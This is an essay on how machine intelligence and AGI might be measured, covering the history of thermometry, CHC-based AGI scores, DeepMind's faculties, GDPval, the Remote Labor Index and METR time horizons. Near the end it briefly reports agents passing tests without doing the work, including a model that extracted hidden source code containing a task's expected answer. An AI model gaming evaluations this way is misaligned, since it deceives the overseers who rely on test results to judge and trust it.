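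Theory helped to close the gap. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits Joseph Black's work of about 1760 with making it possible to distinguish a true thermometer from a thermoscope. Physicists later defined absolute temperature without reference to any particular fluid, and corrected their instruments in stages to match it. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage builds on the one before and may correct it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* includes his example of scratched glasses that still work well enough for him to see the scratches.

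### Which steps has intelligence taken?

| Step | Temperature | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting notion | Felt warmth | Everyday judgments of who is clever |
| Instrument that ranks | Thermoscope | Tests that rank people or systems |
| Correction of the starting notion | Lukewarm water that feels both warm and cool | Sometimes, but disputed |
| Fixed points | Freezing water and steam | None |
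| Equal intervals | Mixing experiments, then theory | None agreed |
| Theory of the quantity | Thermodynamics | None agreed |

Tests can correct first impressions of intelligence. ELIZA impressed some of its users, but a few well-chosen questions would have exposed its limits. It is harder to know which to trust when a test conflicts with a solid reputation. The lukewarm water is an easier case because the two hands contradict each other. Boring accepted both the army surgeons' low scores and their reputations as good surgeons. He compared intelligence to an engine's power, and suggested that the surgeons had succeeded slowly, as a weak engine climbs a hill in low gear.

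A fixed point for intelligence would be a person, system or task that represents the same amount every time. The average adult is not a stable one, because psychologists put the average adult's mental age at about sixteen before the army tests of the First World War and about fourteen after them. A frozen copy of an AI model would be steadier, since testers could rerun it at any time. But a model that is good at arithmetic and bad at chess problems marks a different level on each test, whereas steam brings mercury, alcohol and air thermometers to the same temperature.

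Test scores also lack equal intervals. A rise from 60 to 70 on a test may represent a smaller improvement than a rise from 80 to 90, yet an average treats them alike. Some psychologists are optimistic about finding proper units, because no quantity in science had them from the start. The psychologist Joel Michell replies that success in measuring temperature doesn't show that everything that varies by degree is a quantity. Some attributes may have only an order, with no distances to measure. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, examines this dispute for attributes such as happiness and concludes that the pessimists have not proved their case, but that the optimists still have a lot to do.

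The lack of a theory is probably less serious. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes AI evaluations for often relying on ad hoc benchmarks with no coherent theory behind them, but early thermometers had little theory either. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes that Fahrenheit built his mercury thermometer long before physicists established the conservation of energy.

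Rough knowledge can expose a bad scale even without much theory. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the temperature of kilns too hot for mercury thermometers, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees, and silver appeared to melt at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that anyone who used silver crucibles knew how soon silver melts once it is bright red.

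AI testers have Wedgwood's problem when a system outperforms every human, because human percentiles can't distinguish between scores above the best human's. They can use a check like Daniell's. If a system scored far above all people on a planning test but could not arrange a simple meeting, the testers would have good reason to doubt the scale.

*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life. Intelligence may be more like quality of life, since a better instrument would not settle whether Deep Blue had enough breadth to count as intelligent.

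### Measuring generality instead

Researchers could stop trying to measure intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (*On the Measure of a Model*, 2025) propose measuring *generality* instead, meaning how well a model performs across a range of tasks. They compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark that many people treat as a test of intelligence, with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that scored higher on one did not necessarily score higher on the other.

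Dhar and colleagues reject the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and see no need to suppose that one inner capacity explains success. They define the generality of a model M as its expected score:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here f<sub>M</sub>(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up.

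This has the advantage that nobody has to show that a hidden quantity exists, and testers can change the tasks as people's uses for AI change. They can also estimate how precise the result is. If they draw tasks independently from Q, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 100 tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one. But Freiesleben notes that benchmark designers often choose material because it is available rather than representative.

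An average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only on the hardest tasks and another only on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and write ψ<sub>M</sub>(h) for the model's average score at each difficulty. Generality is then the reciprocal of the spread of this curve:

$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}, \qquad S_M^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h_M)^2\,\psi_M(h)\,dh$$

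The term h̄<sub>M</sub> is the average difficulty, weighted by the model's success. The spread is small when a model succeeds on easy tasks and fails on all tasks above some difficulty. But if one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 10, their spreads are about 0.29 and 9.1, so the weaker model counts as roughly 32 times as general. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how difficult a task the model can solve.

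Giving up the construct also has a drawback. A well-supported network gives testers some reason to expect success on tasks that nobody sampled, whereas an average over Q covers only the tasks in Q. Dhar and colleagues answer that tasks can make overlapping demands, which may explain why scores correlate without any appeal to intelligence. That may well be right, but testers would then need to know which demands overlap.

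They also need to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares for all three sports and succeeds, while another prepares only for handball and badminton and fails at polo. The successful engineer knew the full list in advance, so the example mostly shows that having the right list is useful.

Suppose one robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.9 at badminton and 0.3 at polo, and a second scores 0.6 at everything. If the sports come up equally often, the first robot has the higher average, 0.7. If polo comes up 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, its average falls to 0.42 and the second robot ranks higher. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but someone has to decide what it should represent. A company could base Q on what its customers ask for, without any notion of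 intelligence. The score would measure how useful a model is to those customers, and a company with different customers could reasonably rank the same models in the opposite order.

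## Can intelligence be divided into human mental abilities?

Testers could build a benchmark around people in general instead of one company's customers. Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting human mental abilities, and two recent projects use their work to define what a generally intelligent machine should be able to do.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The most influential list is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as memory span. One version, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, has 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal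 dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The broad abilities include smell, touch and control of movement.

Psychologists arrived at this list by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). He proposed a single general ability to explain this. Carroll's 1993 survey of later studies established the three layers.

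A small example shows how the method works. Suppose people take two tests of knowledge and two of fluid reasoning. Each test correlates at 0.8 with the ability behind it, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5 with each other. The correlations between scores are then:

$$\text{same ability: } 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64 \qquad \text{different abilities: } 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

A psychologist has only the correlations of 0.64 and 0.32, and uses *factor analysis* to infer the abilities behind them. The two pairs of tests with high correlations suggest two broad abilities. Unrelated abilities would give correlations of zero between the pairs, so the 0.32s suggest something more general that influences both. Real data are much messier, and psychologists have revised their list of broad abilities several times. McGrew counted long-term memory as one of his 16 abilities, while newer lists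 separate storing a memory from retrieving it.

Factor analysis can find only abilities that vary between people. If everyone could do something equally well, their scores would not correlate with anything, and the ability would be missing from the list however important it was.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, including McGrew, turn the CHC model into a test for machines in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out smell, touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Each of the ten remaining abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

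| Ability | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped bottle; get top marks in advanced school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the letters in a word; find typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern of shapes; work out what someone else knows | 0 | 7 |
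| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story or a face in a new session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture; rotate shapes; generate images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
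| Speed | React to a signal; copy text; sort numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some sources, including Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), use a total of 58 for GPT-5, but the ten scores in the latest version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper add up to 57.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind these numbers, give examples and often name an existing benchmark with a pass mark, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. Instead, people grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. Graders should also reword questions to catch memorised answers. This approach should help the definition remain usable after any one benchmark becomes outdated, though two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

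The human standard also varies from task to task. A system must reach the 90th percentile of people to get full marks on the pattern puzzles, but it only has to match the average well-educated adult on reaction time. The top mark in an advanced school exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of those who take it. One point depends partly on generating short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which very few people could do without equipment. A typical well-educated adult would therefore score less than 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a "highly proficient" person, but they give no human totals, so it is hard to know how rare such a person would be.

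### Why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories

To test storage, a grader gives the system something to remember, such as a phone number, a short story or the names that go with several faces. After the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the grader asks about the material in a new session, with internet search and other external tools switched off. GPT-5 scored zero for linking things together (out of 4 points), remembering the gist of stories and events (out of 3) and exact recall (out of 3).

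GPT-5's memory fails differently from a forgetful person's. A language model does most of its learning in training, before anyone uses it. During a conversation it can also draw on its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time, but a new session starts with a new window, so the phone number is gone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. The comparison is a good one because some patients with amnesia know a great deal from before their injury but retain almost nothing new.

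They warn that a system could score 90 overall and still have this defect, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Fourati would replace the simple average with a measure that penalises gaps.

Engineers often get around the problem by putting more text into the context window or having software look up old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They think long contexts use a lot of computation and expect them to fail on work that depends on days or weeks of experience.

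Suppose a chatbot writes notes after each conversation and reads them before the next, so that it gets the phone number right. The rules are unclear about whether the notes count as an external tool, and therefore about whether the chatbot deserves the points. Under a purely output-based definition it does, because the user asked for the number and got it. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability or only compensates for lacking it, which makes their assessment depend partly on how the system produces its answers. That may be unnecessary, because if note-taking breaks down over several weeks of work, a test that lasts several weeks will reveal it.

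Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website, so the 57 should not be taken to describe the best systems of 2026. At least one gap has probably narrowed. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which graders test with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this skill to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But adaptation is worth only one point out of 100, and keeping track of a game does not show that a system can recall a story two days later.

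### Google DeepMind's list

Burnell and colleagues also propose ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, so they can include an ability even if healthy people hardly differ in it.

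The two lists look similar but divide the same abilities in different places.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | One of the ten | Part of executive functions |
| Working out what others think | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Part of social cognition |
| Mathematics | One of the ten | Part of reasoning and of problem solving |
| Speed | One of the ten | Measured separately |
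| Noticing one's own errors | Not listed separately | Part of metacognition |

The DeepMind framework defines the human comparison more clearly. The machine and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The machine's result for each of the ten faculties is the percentage of these adults it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues don't combine the percentages into a total.

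They describe a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in 11 would. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

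So far the framework is mainly a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, and they say good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, they launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to get more tests built.

They also don't stay entirely neutral about how a system works. They want to judge a system by what it accomplishes, yet add that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. If a system gives the right answers by matching patterns, its outputs alone may not reveal that.

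### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists grouped the CHC abilities by how scores vary among people, but AI models may vary differently. Krakauer points out that people are a natural population, whereas engineers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Developers also tune their models to known benchmarks. Krakauer found that the pattern of correlations among models' benchmark scores changed as new kinds of model arrived.

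Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict well how people will do on other mental tasks, but they say this may not hold for AI, which is partly why they give all ten abilities equal weight. That precaution is sensible, but if the correlations might not carry over to machines, the list's categories, which psychologists inferred from those correlations, might not either.

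GPT-5's scores suggest that its abilities may divide differently from human ones. In working memory, it earned both points for text, neither of the points for sound and one of the four for images and video. In speed, it earned the points for reading, writing and arithmetic and none of the other seven, several of which involve pictures or sound. The kind of input seems to affect its scores at least as much as whether a task tests memory or speed. One model is not much evidence, but someone who had studied only GPT-5 would be unlikely to come up with the CHC list.

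The choice of categories also affects the total score. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined storage and retrieval, as McGrew's older list does, GPT-5 would have scored 2 out of 10 for long-term memory. Its average across nine equally weighted abilities would then have been 61 rather than 57, with no change in what it can do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains and gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with no body could get full marks in the four cognitive domains and still score only 50 per cent.

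### Do test items keep their meaning?

A test item designed for people may measure something different when a machine takes it. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' working memory tasks, the test-taker receives the list "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and has to put the three nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person who hears the list once has to remember the words while sorting them. A language model still has the words in its context window as it answers, so it needs hardly any memory, much like a person sorting a written list.

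Some items are harder for language models than for people. Hendrycks and colleagues test basic reading by asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry", which is easy for anyone who can see the letters. Language models usually receive text in chunks that can be longer than a letter, so a model may have to know how a chunk is spelled before it can count the letters. GPT-4 got no marks for letters but full marks for writing, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

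Speed has a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues note that a system's response time depends partly on its hardware and network connection. The same model could score higher on speed by running on a faster computer, which has no equivalent in people.

Psychologists already have a name for what these items may lack. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to. For people and machines, the condition would be:

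$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability}, \text{person}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability}, \text{machine})$$

Testers can't observe an ability directly, so they have to look for indirect signs of it. For instance, they could lengthen the list of nonsense words in a memory test from three to twelve. People would do much worse on the longer list. If a model did equally well on both, the longer list would be a harder test of memory for people but not for the model.

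Decades of research on human test-takers can't settle whether machine intelligence can be divided into human mental abilities, because that research didn't test machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the CHC approach with a century of test construction, but finds that testers still have to use discretion when adapting the tests. As a result, the machine version is less stable than the original theory.

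If a tester only wants to know whether a system can alphabetise three nonsense words, the mechanism it uses doesn't matter. It matters when the tester uses the result to predict something else. A person who does well on the memory items will probably be good at following complicated spoken instructions, but GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and zero with sound. Burnell and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by ignoring the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which they think may be specific to human brains. They propose to measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

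### Are humans the right model?

A list of human abilities will also miss some that machines have and people don't. Burnell and colleagues mention generating images directly and perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They also treat reading text as a separate form of perception in AI, because people can take in text only through a sense such as sight or touch. They expect machines to develop further abilities that don't fit the list.

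Hendrycks and colleagues answer that we have to start somewhere, and that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". If a machine is supposed to have the breadth of a human mind, it is reasonable to find out what human minds can do and check whether the machine can do it too. The CHC model also has the advantage that psychologists finished most of it before modern AI existed, so nobody can have chosen the abilities to make a particular AI system look good or bad.

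*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. It also argues that humans are not general in any formal sense, so matching them makes a machine comparable to people rather than generally intelligent. The first objection is largely practical, and a well-chosen sample of people, such as DeepMind's, would deal with much of it. The second is correct, but many people who ask about AGI want that comparison.

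The defenders' reply supports comparing machines with people more than it supports using any particular list. CHC describes how people differ from one another rather than what they can all do. Almost everyone can remember today what happened yesterday, so human memory tests measure how well people do it. GPT-5 got zero because it could not do it at all. Hendrycks and colleagues caught this mainly because they required the questions to come in a new session, a rule that no human test needs.

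A machine could also be intelligent without resembling us. Coelho Mollo holds that a notion of intelligence should not favour one species. This condition counts against treating 100 points as a definition of intelligence. The scores make more sense as a measure of how closely a machine matches an educated person's breadth of abilities.

Even then, it is unclear what a low score would mean in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complex social interactions. They say researchers still need to test whether these weaknesses predict failure at real-world work.

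## Can intelligence be measured by paid work?

Researchers can test work directly instead of testing mental abilities and hoping that they predict success at work. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI wrote the charter in 2018. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a newer statement of principles in which chief executive Sam Altman puts less emphasis on AGI. But people still quote the old definition, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has contained terms that depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

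### What the charter leaves open

A tester would have to decide which work counts. Looking after a child is valuable work, but a nanny is paid for it and a parent isn't. The tester would also have to decide whether to include manual labour, since a system without a body can't lay bricks however intelligent it is.

"Most" could refer to occupations, workers or wages. An economy might have 50 translators who earn $30,000 each, 40 bookkeepers who earn $40,000 each and 10 lawyers who earn $400,000 each. A machine that outperformed the translators and bookkeepers but not the lawyers would beat people in two of the three occupations. Those two occupations account for 90 per cent of the workers but only 44 per cent of the wages.

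The tester also needs to decide whether to compare the machine with typical workers or the best ones, and to find someone who can judge the results. A machine might write slightly worse reports than a person at a hundredth of the cost, and many customers would consider that better. The term "highly autonomous" also doesn't specify how much human help is allowed.

### GDPval: comparing finished work

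OpenAI's own researchers have made many of these choices in a benchmark. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built it in four steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 per cent of US gross domestic product.
2. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of the tasks involved were digital. A language model, GPT-4o, decided which tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
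3. They hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task.
4. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by a human professional, and ranked it.

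In 2025, the best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. The study did not include any of today's leading models.

Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71 per cent of the time. If one product in each pair really is better, and graders make mistakes independently and equally often, that rate of agreement means each grader picks the better product about 82 per cent of the time. A model whose work was better every time would then win only about 82 per cent of its comparisons. Mistakes would presumably become rarer as the difference in quality grew, but grading errors still pull scores towards 50 per cent.

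The graders considered appearance as well as accuracy. Claude did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told it to check its work carefully. Better prompting raised its win rate by five percentage points. The comparison wasn't fully blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

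GDPval leaves out physical work and work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's private software or knowing things nobody has written down. Each task comes with everything needed to complete it. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete projects that clients paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which judges consider its finished work at least as good as the human professional's.

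In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or one project in forty. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model of that name scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent.

It may seem odd that models nearly matched professionals on GDPval in the same year that the best agent failed 39 freelance projects out of 40. Part of the explanation is probably the size of the unit. Suppose a project has three parts, and a model does each part well enough 70 per cent of the time. If the parts are independent, the whole project is good enough only 34 per cent of the time:

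$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

This also helps explain how scores can rise so quickly. If the model improves to 90 per cent on each part, it completes 73 per cent of the projects.

### METR's time horizon

Neither percentage measures how large a piece of work a system can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure this with the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An agent may finish a task that takes people two hours in far less time, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs.

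METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate of the time. An agent then attempts each task six times, and software checks the results.

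METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. In simplified notation:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which the fraction is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and that its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes. These two figures make b about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 27 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

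The 50 per cent chance here is an average across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help only on the tasks with mixed results.

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they estimated OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold on the older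 trend.

Hours of human work give different tasks a common unit, but equal steps in time are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. A reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), finds that the time people need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks can also rank differently in difficulty for people and for models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for models, and that some tasks that take people a very long time take models only moments.

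### How reliable is reliable enough?

Few employers would keep someone who failed half their tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at both levels of reliability, and they look quite different from those for later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 55 minutes | about 20 minutes | about 3 |
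| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | about 14 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March, and Cotra (2026) then put the longer horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took eight hours or more, even after a recent expansion from 170 tasks (METR, 2026).

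A simple theory of the gap between the two horizons is that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and we could find the 80 per cent horizon from:

$$0.8 = 0.5^{\,t/h} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 0.32\,h$$

This predicts 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the reported 20. But it predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.6, far more than METR's estimates. Either the newer models fail a surprising number of short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, or the fitted curve is misleading.

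Both may be true. METR (2026) found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50 per cent horizon and shortens the 80 per cent one. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizon would still drop a lot, from about 9 hours at 50 per cent to about 2 hours at 80 per cent, a ratio of between 4 and 5 instead of 14.

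Some work demands much more than 80 per cent reliability. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The half-minute figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much a statement like "this model can do two hours of work" depends on the pass mark.

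### Why the scores disagree

GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person a week, but it produces work as good as a professional's on only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One request from a listed occupation | A whole freelance project | A self-contained task, mostly technical |
| Who or what decides | Experts in the occupation | Judges who compare it with a professional's work | Mostly software |
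| Result | Share of wins and ties | Share of projects done well enough | Human time at a chosen success rate |

A model that writes excellent code but produces ugly slides might do well on METR's tests and badly on GDPval. Software can confirm that a program runs, but not that a client would be happy with it. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when software checked it.

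Even on the same work, two scoring methods can rank models differently. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Anthropic lists both rubric scores and Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.8 per cent on the rubric and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2, but Gemini's Elo rating was 1,611 and Opus's was 1,800. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would win about three in four comparisons with Gemini. The two models met the rubric's requirements about equally often, but Opus was much better at whatever the rubric left out.

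Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the work. The horizon METR (2026) measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Results from actual workplaces are lower than the time horizons suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. The agents managed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involved in running models.

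*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because busy people sometimes hand over tasks that are badly described or impossible, which benchmark designers try to remove. Extrapolating from a general index also adds error. But these problems probably don't explain all of a 33-fold gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a consistent result from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them top its general capability index.

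### A job is more than its tasks

Suppose a bookkeeper notices that a supplier has billed the company twice. She decides to sort it out before Friday's payments, asks the warehouse whether a second delivery arrived, and later makes sure the tax return reflects the correction. Someone could turn each of these steps into a test, such as "Compare these two invoices," which would be easy for a current model. But a model that passes every test might still let the company pay twice if nobody asks it to compare the invoices.

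Whoever splits the job into tasks has already noticed the problem, put the steps in order and decided how they fit together. METR makes a related distinction when it refuses to count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. It defines a long task as one that people can't easily divide up, such as fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

METR also gives reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the task, so they are more like new hires than experienced employees. Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that software can't score. METR's November update included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none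 of them useful.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI researchers used agents more at every stage of their work between January and August 2026, but still rarely used them for high-level planning. That might be because agents plan badly, or because researchers like choosing their own research.

Jobs can still be tested. A tester could put a system in charge of a simulated company's books for a month, tell it nothing about the double billing, and check the accounts at the end. The whole month would count as a single task, but it would be expensive to run, and people could reasonably disagree about how well it had gone. The Remote Labor Index partly does this by using whole projects, but in freelance work the client has usually noticed the need and written the brief.

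### Does the market measure intelligence?

The main objection to measuring intelligence by paid work is that the price of work depends on much more than the intelligence it takes. Wages depend on how many people want a job done and how many can do it. Licensing laws can raise a profession's pay without making its work harder. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the value of each GDPval task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. By this method, a seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. If a shortage of workers doubled the wage, the same task would be worth $700, though it would be no harder.

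AI can also change these values. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a website for freelancers. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. The freelancers presumably hadn't become less intelligent. Elsewhere AI has increased spending, and *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

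This creates a problem for the charter's definition, because a machine could stop qualifying as AGI even though its abilities haven't changed. Suppose a machine outperforms people at work worth $60 out of every $100 in the economy. That is "most" of the valuable work, so the machine qualifies. Competition between machines then cuts the price of that work by 80 per cent, to $12, while the other $40 stays the same. The machine now outperforms people at only $12 worth of work out of $52, or 23 per cent, and no longer qualifies.

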